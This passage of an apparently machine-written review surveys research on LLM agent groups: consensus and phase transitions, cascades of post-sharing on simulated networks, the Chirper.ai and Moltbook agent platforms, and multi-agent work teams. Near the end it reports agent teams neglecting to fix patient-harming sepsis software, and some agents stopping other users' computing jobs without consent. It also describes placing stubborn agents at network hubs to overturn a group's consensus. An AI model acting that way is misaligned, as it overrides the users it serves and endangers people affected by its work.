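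This disagreement limits how well anyone can predict a group's outcome from its description. If 70 percent of runs end with a clear majority and 30 percent with a split, using one run's outcome to predict another's would be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always predicting a majority would be right 70 percent of the time, and no method that uses only the description could do better. A forecaster who also knows the agents' first answers might do better, because those answers already differ between runs. Repeated runs from identical first answers would show how much knowing them helps.

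A forecast of the distribution of group outcomes can still be accurate. El and colleagues simulated groups by drawing each agent's next opinion at random from the fitted rule's probabilities. They then sorted the groups into five categories by outcome, such as a lasting majority or a majority that switched sides. The simulated share of groups in each category was off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics, and by about 10 in the worst case. The simulated agents switched back and forth between opinions too often, but these errors largely canceled out in the group results.

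### The social temperature

To find out how close the groups were to a phase transition, El and colleagues replaced h in the fitted rule with h/τ, where τ is a *social temperature*. Setting τ = 1 leaves the fitted rule unchanged. The agent in the worked example, with h = 1.06, agrees 99 percent of the time at τ = 0.25, 74 percent at τ = 1 and 57 percent at τ = 4.

They simulated the rule for 500 rounds at each of 41 temperatures and discarded the first 200 rounds. They calculated the susceptibility, which is the number of agents times the variance over time of the size of the net opinion. The susceptibility is small at high temperatures, where the net opinion stays near zero, and at low temperatures, where the group is locked into one arrangement. It peaks in between, and they took the temperature at the peak as the critical temperature. With only 32 agents, the change between the two regimes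 is a blurred version of a phase transition.

For every model and both types of question, the average critical temperature was above 1. The fitted groups, which have a temperature of 1, are therefore on the ordered side, where agents reinforce their neighbors' views and weak opinions do not last. This agrees with the observed rise in conviction. However, other temperatures have been tested only in simulations of the fitted rule. Nobody has raised a real group's social temperature past the critical point, and it is unclear how to do so, since social temperature is not the language model's sampling temperature.

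### A threshold for biased consensus

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) used the sampling temperature as the control parameter. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed stock portfolios and revised them after reading each other's proposals. In another, six agents judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At sampling temperatures below 0.5, the groups soon settled on portfolios dominated by American stocks in the first task and on answers written by their own model in the second. Higher temperatures weakened both biases.

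To explain this, Okawa used a formula much like that of De Marzo's group. If m is the current lead of one option, the lead in the next round is on average

tanh[(λzm + h)/T],

where z is the number of other agents that each agent sees, λ is the influence of each of them, h is a preference that all the agents share, and T is the sampling temperature. The ratio λz/T plays the part of the majority force β, so its critical value is again about 1 when there is no preference. Suppose λ is 0.15 and each agent sees ten others. At T = 1 the ratio is 1.5, so the group forms a majority. Raising T to 2, or letting each agent see only five others, lowers the ratio to 0.75, and the majority disappears.

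The formula implies that larger groups are more prone to biased consensus if every agent sees all the others. This assumes that each additional neighbor has as much influence as the last. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that influence hardly grew beyond five participants, so the threshold may not extend to large groups. Okawa varied group size systematically only in simulations of the formula.

In those calculations, 1,000 agents change sharply from no consensus to biased consensus, while 11 agents change gradually. Real groups of 11 also changed gradually when they chose between two letters or decided whether Jane or John should do a stereotyped task. A finite-size effect would look like this, but a system with no phase transition could also change gradually. The evidence for a phase transition would be stronger if the change became sharper as real groups grew.

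Conformity may not be the cause of agreement in some of these groups. Okawa's estimates of λ from the debates over Jane and John were negative for the GPT models, meaning that these models leaned slightly away from the others' choices. Their agreement at low temperatures could come from a shared preference, as on De Nobili's grids.

### Mixing different agents

Okawa's formula also predicts that mixing different agents smooths the transition. For example, if agents respond to the majority with tanh(2m) and have no preference of their own, the group settles with about 98 percent on one side. If half of them instead prefer one option and half prefer the other equally strongly, their responses are tanh(2m + 1) and tanh(2m − 1). The average of these two curves is less steep near an even split, where a lead of 0.01 draws an average response of only 0.0084, compared with 0.02 without the preferences.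 The lead therefore shrinks to zero, and the group stays evenly split.

Okawa tested this with groups of three agents, running GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. As Okawa varied an artificial bias toward one option, the final net opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. The study's best evidence is that the formula closely predicted the mixed results using parameters fitted only to the single-model groups.

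Mixing agents with different sampling temperatures had less effect. In the investment task, it lowered the bias from 0.918 to 0.898, with a standard error of about 0.01 on each figure, and the improvement in returns was smaller than its uncertainty. Differences between agents can also make a change more abrupt. In the opinion models described earlier, a fixed set of contrarians turned a gradual transition into a jump.

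### What the messages add

El's rule reduces each message to the side it supports, but the agents read more than that. When El and colleagues fitted separate weights for neighbors who held the correct answer, friendly neighbors had about 11 to 17 percent more weight when they were right than when they were wrong. The fitted weights measure this difference but don't explain it. Arguments for correct answers may be more convincing, or the agents may recognize a correct answer once another agent mentions it.

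In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) altered the messages in debates between three agents, using two of the same models as El's group. A neighbor's reasoning generally had more influence than its bare answer. The influence of identical text also depended on whether the prompt attributed it to another agent or to the agent reading it, and a good track record had more influence than professional status. A coupling fitted to one kind of message may therefore be wrong for another, even if the agents and the network stay the same.

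*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar effect in pairs of Qwen3-4B agents, one right and one wrong. Sending the full reasoning instead of only the answer made both agents easier to persuade. The share of wrong agents that corrected themselves rose by 12 to 42 percentage points, but the share of right agents that kept their answer fell by 16 to 38 points. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that weaker models are less able to judge the quality of other agents' arguments, and that pressure from a majority discourages agents from correcting the majority's mistakes.

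Persuasion may also explain less of the accuracy gains in El's mathematics groups than it appears to. The agents had to answer without working through the problems, so the messages may have helped mainly by supplying the missing reasoning. Batra and colleagues controlled for the effect of extra reasoning by letting other agents reconsider the same questions alone for as many rounds. Debate improved accuracy over a vote among independent agents by only about one percentage point in two of the three models, and by less in the third. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than among agents that reconsidered alone.

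El and colleagues suggest adding numerical summaries of the messages to the fitted rule, so that a neighbor's weight depends on what it writes. They also propose deliberately changing messages, ties or first opinions to see whether the rule predicts the result. Such experiments would test whether the couplings describe causes or only patterns in the recorded debates.

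## Posts spreading through networks of language-model agents

The messages in El's groups could influence an agent in ways that a short formula did not capture. Baumann and Starnini avoided this problem by telling each agent only how many of its contacts had shared a post. They could then measure an agent's response to every count it might see, and use the results to predict how far a post would spread.

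### A decision to share

Each network had 1,000 agents, all running mistral:7b, a small model by the standards of 2026. The first version has 7.3 billion parameters (Mistral AI, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). Each agent received a prompt describing it as a social media user trying to maximize engagement. The prompt included a post and the statement that m of the k peers the agent follows supported it. The agent then answered yes or no to whether it would share the post. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

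At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents had already shared the post. In each round, if more of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the program asked the agent whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance if more of its contacts shared, but it had no memory of having declined. Sharing was permanent, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers. The tipping share is the fraction of initial sharers at which the post reaches half of the network.

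The researchers used three kinds of network. Two were random, with agents averaging two contacts in one and five in the other. In the third, agents joined one at a time and each linked to three existing agents, which produces a few *hubs*, agents with far more contacts than the rest. Most agents in this network had three to five contacts, but the largest hub had 155.

### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

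To measure the individual rule, Baumann and Starnini sent the model the same prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k, covering 147 values of k. The response f(m, k) is the share of yes answers.

Threshold models like Granovetter's usually assume that people respond either to the fraction of their contacts who have acted or to the number, but the agents responded to both. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent shared it was at most 0.01 for every post. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

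An agent's response depends on both numbers in the prompt, how many contacts it has and how many of them have shared the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about 6 or 7 of them had. With 50 contacts it took 9 to 15, and with 152 contacts it took 12 to 18. The number needed rises much more slowly than the number of contacts, so the fraction needed falls from about 30 percent to about 10 percent. These measurements do not explain why the model responds this way. Group size also affected how agents responded in the experiments by De Marzo's group and by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou.

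The content of a post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When an agent had three contacts and one of them had shared the post about guns, the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For the other posts, the probability was between 0.02 and 0.23.

### From one decision to a whole cascade

An agent may face the same post several times, so f(m, k) is not yet the probability that it ends up sharing. An agent with m sharing contacts has had a chance to share at each number from 1 to m. Its decisions are independent, because it has no memory, so the probability that it declined every time is the product of the separate probabilities of declining. The *effective response*, the probability that it has shared by then, is

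F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Suppose an agent has three contacts and decides whether to share a post each time another of them shares it. If it hasn't yet shared the post, it does so with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared, 0.5 when two have and 0.9 when all three have. The probability that it declines all three times is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, so F(3, 3), the probability that it has shared after all three exposures, is 0.96. After two exposures, F(2, 3) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 probability of sharing at the second decision alone.

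The outcome would be the same on average if the agent instead drew a fixed threshold at the start: 1 with probability 0.2, 2 with probability 0.4, 3 with probability 0.36, and otherwise a threshold it never reaches. With repeated exposure, noisy agents therefore behave like Granovetter's agents with randomly drawn fixed thresholds, and the order in which they decide does not affect the final result.

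To get from agents to the network, Baumann and Starnini used equations from *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007), by Gleeson and Cahalane. Let s be the share of first sharers, and let q be the probability that an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link eventually shares. Then

q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ wₖ A(k, q).

An agent at the end of a link shares either because it was a first sharer (the first term) or because enough of its other contacts shared (the second). The weight wₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. It equals k pₖ/⟨k⟩, where pₖ is the share of agents with k contacts and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts. Hubs have a larger weight than their numbers suggest because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when each of the k − 1 others does so with probability q:

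A(k, q) = Σₘ C(k − 1, m) qᵐ (1 − q)^(k − 1 − m) F(m, k),

where C(k − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m sharers from k − 1 contacts.

The equation is called *self-consistent* because q appears on both sides. It can be solved by starting with q = 0, calculating the right side, and putting the result back in until q stops changing. If every agent is like the one in the example and 5 percent share at the start, q goes from 0 to 0.050, 0.069 and 0.077, and settles at 0.083. A similar sum over all three contacts gives the final size of the cascade, about 10 percent of the network.

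This is a mean-field calculation, but it accounts for how many contacts each agent has. It assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other and that well-connected agents don't preferentially link to one another.

### Predicted and observed tipping shares

The table gives the tipping shares that the theory predicts from the measured response, as percentages of the network.

| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
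|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Migration must be stopped | above 30 | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7 | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Baumann and Starnini then ran the cascades with live agents, 100 times for each combination of post, network and initial share of agents spreading the post. In the random network with five contacts, the four posts tipped at initial shares of 5.9 to 20.6 percent, very close to the predicted 5.8 to 21.1 percent. In the network with hubs, they tipped at 5.6 to 14.7 percent, slightly above the predicted 4.4 to 13.3 percent. The researchers attribute such deviations near the tipping point to finite-size effects.

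The theory also predicted which cascades would jump in size. In the sparsest network, three of the posts spread gradually further as the share of first sharers rose, while the post about guns jumped to 73 percent of the network at a share of 1.6 percent. The difference depends on how many other agents one new sharer can lead to share the post without help from other sharers. If this number is above 1, even a tiny group of first sharers sets off a large cascade. It was 0.79 for the post about guns, close enough to 1 that a small group sufficed, and at most 0.33 for the others. Gleeson and Cahalane had shown that cascades in sparse networks, which typically grow continuously, can jump under certain conditions.

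This success was to be expected, because the prompt contained only the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to all three. Drawing each decision at random from f(m, k) is therefore statistically the same as querying the model, and the mean-field theory of such cascades was already well established. The experiment mainly confirms that the measurement was complete. But the post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier among live agents than the measured response predicted, which is puzzling because nothing else in the prompt could have influenced them.

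### The error from averaging over contacts

The more informative result came from leaving out the number of contacts. The researchers averaged the response curves for all numbers of contacts into one curve that depends only on the fraction of contacts who share the post, then used it to predict the cascades again. In the network with hubs, the error in predicted final size, averaged over different starting shares of sharers, ranged from 17 to 38 percent of all agents, depending on the post. With the averaged curve, a post was predicted to take over this network when 1 percent of agents or fewer shared it at first, while the full response curves put that threshold at 4 to 13 percent.

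Hubs cause this error. Only 11 percent of the agents had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for most of the different values of k and so contributed 94 percent of the average. The average agent in the calculation therefore behaved like a hub, which needs a much smaller fraction of its contacts to have shared a post before sharing it than a typical agent does. For "Migration must be limited", the averaged curve reaches a probability of one half when 20 percent of contacts have shared, compared with 37 to 46 percent for agents with three to five contacts.

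Giving every value of k the same weight works poorly for such a network. When Baumann and Starnini instead weighted each k by how often a link leads to an agent with that k, the mean error over all posts and networks fell from 14 percent of agents to 7.6 percent. The error was still at least 4.2 percent in every case.

They also gave every agent the response curve of an agent with 155 contacts, which resembles measuring agents in one large group. When agents applied this curve to the fraction of their contacts who had shared a post, every post took over every network, even when only 0.5 percent of agents shared it at first, the smallest share tested. When agents applied it to the number of contacts who had shared, posts hardly spread, because few agents have enough contacts to reach the number that an agent with 155 contacts needs.

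To separate the effect of unequal numbers of contacts from that of the average number, the researchers started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts and gradually moved links to better-connected agents. The averaging error was zero at first because all agents had the same number of contacts. It rose to between 17 and 30 percent of agents by the end, although the average was still seven contacts.

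### Why one correction factor is not enough

Near a tipping point, a small error in the measured response can greatly change the prediction because sharers bring in other sharers. Suppose the error adds one sharer to the prediction, who brings in g more on average, each of whom brings in g more. The total number of added sharers is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5, 10 when g is 0.9 and 100 when g is 0.99. The tipping point is where g reaches 1, so measurement errors most affect the prediction people care about most, whether a post will take off.

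Baumann and Starnini showed that the averaging error depends on the post as well as the network, so the error measured for one post can't be used to correct the predictions for others. To a first approximation, the error is a sum over all combinations of m and k. Each term is the gap between the true and the averaged effective response, multiplied by a weight for how often the cascade produces that combination and how far its effects spread. Two posts with equally large gaps overall can therefore have different errors, because their gaps can fall on combinations with different weights. In the random network with five contacts, three posts had almost the same overall gap, but their errors were 3.7, 7.3 and 11.3 percent of agents.

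Averaging usually overestimated how easily a post would spread. In the sparsest network, however, it underestimated the spread of the post about guns by up to half of the population, because agents with few contacts share that post more readily than averaging predicted.

### Costs and limits of the measurement

An agent with k contacts can see k different numbers of sharers, so the number of queries needed to measure the response grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Covering up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. A live cascade in the network with hubs needs at most about 6,000, since each of the 1,000 agents has about six contacts on average and makes at most one decision per contact. Two million queries would therefore be enough for more than 300 live cascades. The measurement is worthwhile for comparing many networks, because the same measured response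 predicts all of them without further queries, provided it covers their numbers of contacts.

The results come from one model, one prompt and four short posts. The agents had no memory and almost no personality, they did not know who had shared the post, and nobody added a comment. Baumann and Starnini have not tested whether rewording the post about guns would change the agents' unusual response to it. All the networks were artificial. The theory is also less accurate in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are often linked to each other.

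Clustering can help a belief spread. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) studied groups of 30 agents that decided whether to believe a prediction of the next day's temperature in Boston. The belief reached 67 percent of agents in clustered networks and 43 percent in nearly random ones with the same average number of contacts. Agents could also give up the belief, but the groups showed hysteresis. Once every agent believed the prediction, they kept believing it even after the researchers removed all the committed believers who had helped it spread.

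But the study relied on the assumption that Baumann and Starnini found unsafe. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how agents responded to different numbers of believers among ten peers, then converted each agent's fraction of believing neighbors into a number out of ten. An agent with two believers among four neighbors would read that five of its ten peers believed the claim. Agents that read the true numbers might respond differently, so the effects may differ in size for them.

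### Committed agents at hubs

Hubs can also be powerful when agents do not know how many contacts anyone has. Passaro and colleagues used the tables of choices from the naming game to test where committed agents are most effective at overturning an established word. In the more unequal of their networks of 10,000 agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the word was 3 percent if they occupied the hubs, 16 percent if placed at random and 35 percent if they had the fewest contacts. In a more equal network, the medians were 6, 13 and 15 percent.

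A rough calculation from the published network figures suggests that the reason is how many encounters involve a committed agent, not how many committed agents there are. In the more unequal network, the average agent has 8.6 contacts, but the best-connected 2.5 percent have about 55 each. If every link is equally likely to be used, they fill 2.5 × 55/8.6, or about 16 percent, of the places in all encounters. The 35 percent of agents with the fewest contacts have four or five each and fill about the same share. Committed agents placed at random also needed to fill about 16 percent. The cascade equations weight agents by their number of contacts for the same reason.

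Results varied widely between models and words, which the medians don't show. For hubs in the more unequal network, the mean was 9 percent, three times the median. In seven cases, all with the least-connected agents recruited first, the established word was replaced only when every agent was committed to the other one. But in six of nine Llama pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to replace the less favored word.

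Passaro and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to give well-connected positions to ordinary agents that never change their choice, without any hacking or deceptive messages. The simulations assume that an agent's rule is the same wherever it sits in the network. The assumption is reasonable in the naming game, where the prompt contains only the last five encounters, but it would not hold for agents that can see how many contacts they have.

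### Influence between different models

All the sharing agents ran the same model, but many real networks will mix models, and a message's effect may depend on which model sends it and which receives it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured this by having seven models classify texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explain their answers. When two models disagreed, one read its own answer and explanation alongside the other's and decided again. The influence score runs from 0, when the other model's answer has no effect, to 1, when the model deciding again always switches.

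Most scores were above 0.5. They varied more with the model receiving the message (standard deviation 0.19) than with the model sending it (0.10). A model's consistency when working alone was a poor guide to how easily other models could sway it. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten attempts for about 98 percent of the texts in the sarcasm task, yet its average score as a receiver was 0.89.

Small changes to the prompt could also make a resistant model easier to sway. Qwen 72B scored only 0.13 when shown an opposing answer from Llama 70B, and often became more confident in its original answer. Removing Qwen's own earlier answer from the prompt raised its score to 0.76. The same change left Llama's score at 0.53.

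Laustsen and colleagues conclude that the behavior of interacting models cannot be inferred from their individual properties. This is true of properties such as size and consistency, but their experiment measured influence by questioning one model at a time with another model's message in the prompt. The same method could supply the individual rules for a mixed group. Seven models form 49 sender-receiver pairs, but senders differed less than receivers, which suggests that using one response rule per receiver, whichever model sends the message, might be a workable first approximation. So far the evidence covers only single exchanges between compressed versions of open-weight models, which may behave differently from the originals.

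Small models were often as persuasive as large ones from the same family in these exchanges, but larger models had an advantage in a version of the naming game. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models from one family in groups of 24 and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label specific to its model. In all seven families tested, the group settled most often on the most capable model's label. When groups mixed only two models, the stronger one's label won in 67 to 83 percent of runs.

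The two findings may be compatible, because the agents in the naming game sent no arguments and began with 20 memories of their own label. Minegishi and colleagues found that larger models more strongly favor whichever label is most common in their memory, so they keep repeating their own label while smaller models switch. The larger models may therefore win because they are slower to change labels, not because they are more persuasive. The researchers estimated the strength of this tendency from the mixed groups' own runs, so they have not yet shown that it can be measured in single agents and used to predict which label will win.

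## Agents on social platforms and in work teams

Baumann and Starnini could predict cascades because they knew everything that might influence an agent's decision. Outside such experiments, agents have long memories, different instructions and open-ended tasks, and there may be no full record of what they read. Two social networks for AI agents and two studies of work teams show which findings from controlled games also hold under these conditions.

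### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network, similar to X, on which every user is a language-model agent. A person writes a short description of the agent, called its backstory, and the agent then runs on its own. The platform repeatedly prompts it to choose an action, such as posting, replying, searching the web or following another agent. The prompt includes the backstory, and the agent has a memory of its past actions. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analyzed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

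Hashemi and Macy first looked for *homophily*, the tendency to connect with similar others. They used software to turn each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then averaged these over an agent's posts to represent the agent. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community in the network as to random agents outside it. To check whether this similarity came before the connection, they compared agents at the time of following. Followed agents were 1.91 times as similar to their followers as unconnected agents were. This figure is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities, although the paper describes it as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow a similar agent.

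Connected agents also became more alike. Their similarity rose about sixfold in a year, even among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. The other agents' posts drifted away from their backstories. Social influence would explain both changes, but so might a change in the software. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper ran its agents on a pool of language-model variants. If the platform replaced some of these during the year, agents could have grown more alike without influencing each other. Comparing connected and unconnected agents over the same months would help separate the two explanations. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

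A post counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates toxic language from 0 to 1. About 31 percent of agents wrote at least one toxic post. These agents were only slightly more likely to connect with one another than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation, the network scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks.

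The spread of two hashtags fits what the cascade experiments found about hubs. #AIRights started with an agent that had 71 followers and involved 1,833 agents, while #KillAllHumans started with an agent that had 9 followers and involved 91. But the hashtags also differ in content, and one cascade of each is not enough to tell which difference mattered.

Hashemi and Macy also trained a small language model to predict from an agent's backstory whether its posts would lean liberal or conservative. When they added the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbors, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, rose from 64.2 to 69.2. For attitudes toward humans, it rose from 80.1 to 83.3. Neighbors therefore provide some information that the backstory lacks, but they would do so even without influencing the agent, because similar agents tend to follow each other.

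This test predicted individual agents, but a model that predicts individuals well may not predict the group well. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, compared individual and group predictions using 9,455 published records of opinion formation among language-model agents. Knowing the neighbors' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but it improved group forecasts only under some of the conditions to which the fitted model was applied. In one comparison, a simple two-state model beat a model that included the network. These records came from experiments, and nobody appears to have predicted a group outcome on an open platform from measurements of single agents.

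### The first two weeks of Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum similar to Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. It is meant for AI agents only, with people as spectators. Meta bought it that March, according to the references in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all accounts have the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything. It was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received. The top 1 percent of accounts received 97 percent of the upvotes. Comments were less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming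 interactions.

The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the last quarter averaged 1.9. Early popularity may have attracted more upvotes, but Price and colleagues point out that early accounts also had more time to collect votes and may have had more skilled owners.

The median account was active for 2.48 minutes, measured from its first action to its last. About 46 percent of accounts acted only once and were counted as active for zero minutes. The theories that work for controlled groups usually assume a fixed set of agents that interact repeatedly, so they do not describe this population.

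*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built a network from a public dataset that ended on February 4. It had 22,021 agents and 209,504 links. Each link pointed from one agent to another that it had answered in a comment or reply. The median agent had five links, while the best-connected had 16,879. There were only 4 replies for every 100 comments, so few exchanges went beyond a comment on a post.

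The two studies differ on how often agents answered each other. About 1 percent of links went both ways in Price's network, compared with 12.9 percent in the network of Li, Ma and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. Price's data left out replies to comments, so an author that answered a commenter under its own post did not create a link back, as it did in the other network. The 12.9 percent corresponds to about 13,500 mutual pairs, and the dataset of Li, Ma and colleagues contains 19,580 replies, enough to account for all of them.

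The samples also differed. Price's data covered four more days but contained only a sixth as many posts. The platform returned no more than 100 comments per post, and Price and colleagues warn that their collection may have missed posts during busy periods. Researchers would need to establish the real network's structure before comparing a predicted network with it.

### How much people controlled the agents

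Moltbook agents follow files written by their human owners. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners probably leave much more to the agent than others. Owners can also tell an agent what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that people could post as any agent.

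Li used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. The software activates agents at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests a person's involvement. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the mean, then classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

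This method may underestimate autonomy, because an agent can wake regularly but post irregularly. If an agent posts on a quarter of its wake-ups, chosen at random, its ratio is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, which is too high to count as autonomous. A 44-hour shutdown of the platform could also have raised ratios. An agent with nine intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 hours has a ratio of 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown.

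Ning Li used the shutdown to test the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterward. Among accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This supports a link between irregular posting and attentive owners, although the overall figure is hard to reconcile with the 54.8 percent reported for the full period. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional content and the characteristics of owners' accounts, were not significantly related to timing.

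Some of the most striking activity clearly did not arise spontaneously from many agents, even if the percentages are uncertain. Four accounts with closely coordinated timing wrote 32 percent of all comments before the platform intervened. Li also traced six widely noticed phenomena, including a lobster-themed religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

### What an outside observer does not know

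Researchers studying a controlled population choose the agents and record everything the agents read, but an outside observer of an open population lacks most of this information.

| | Controlled experiment | Open platform |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rules | Researchers write the prompts and can measure the responses | Private instructions, long memories and owners' interventions all affect behavior |
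| Membership | Fixed | Accounts come and go, and one person can run many |
| Links | Set by the program | Partly visible; on Moltbook, the public data does not show who voted for what |
| Underlying model | Known and usually fixed | Often unknown, and it can change without notice |

Not knowing when the agents' model changes may be the most serious of these gaps. Such a change could alter the rules of thousands of agents at once, and an observer who saw only the posts could mistake the result for a phase transition. A platform's operator knows more than an outsider but may not know everything. Chirper runs its own agents, whereas Moltbook's agents connect from software that their owners control.

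### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Researchers can fix a work team's membership, links and model while keeping the task open-ended. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who shared files but could not message each other.

In one task, agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had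 to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the cost limit.

The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. Software written by teams caught fewer cases than software written by single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

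The second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore could not have predicted its gap on the other, even in the same team structure.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviors were less common in teams, even though a team had nine agents that could have shown them. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for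 the three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This is good evidence, but the researchers did not assign the behaviors at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap.

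The team also tested changes to the group's structure and instructions. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task. The most reliable change was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this combination increased the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. The document did not make agents test more, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made their individual decisions more cautious.

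On the news task, the combination closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points below a single agent. A similar combination worked best when teams of 11 or 12 Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The study covers only Claude models.

Despite these results, a team's behavior may be related to its members' rules. The single-agent test measured a different situation, because an agent responsible for all of the software receives a different prompt from a programmer assigned one part of it. A closer test would give one agent a programmer's assignment, let it discover a fault in somebody else's part, and count how often it acts. Researchers could then check whether these rates predict the results of whole teams.

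### When every user has a separate agent

Members of those teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such agents in 77 scenarios across four settings, comparing one coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of serious harm from multi-agent systems.

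In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had more computing jobs than their shared budget could cover. With Opus 5, teams achieved 7 percent of the best possible value when their agents could not exchange messages and 30 percent when they could, while coordinators achieved 64 percent. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 5 were 2, 12 and 32 percent.

A smaller share of agents ever acted in larger teams. Between teams of 4 and teams of 16, the share fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of active agents per team therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause. Adding an agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

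A group of agents can score well even when its members are in conflict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

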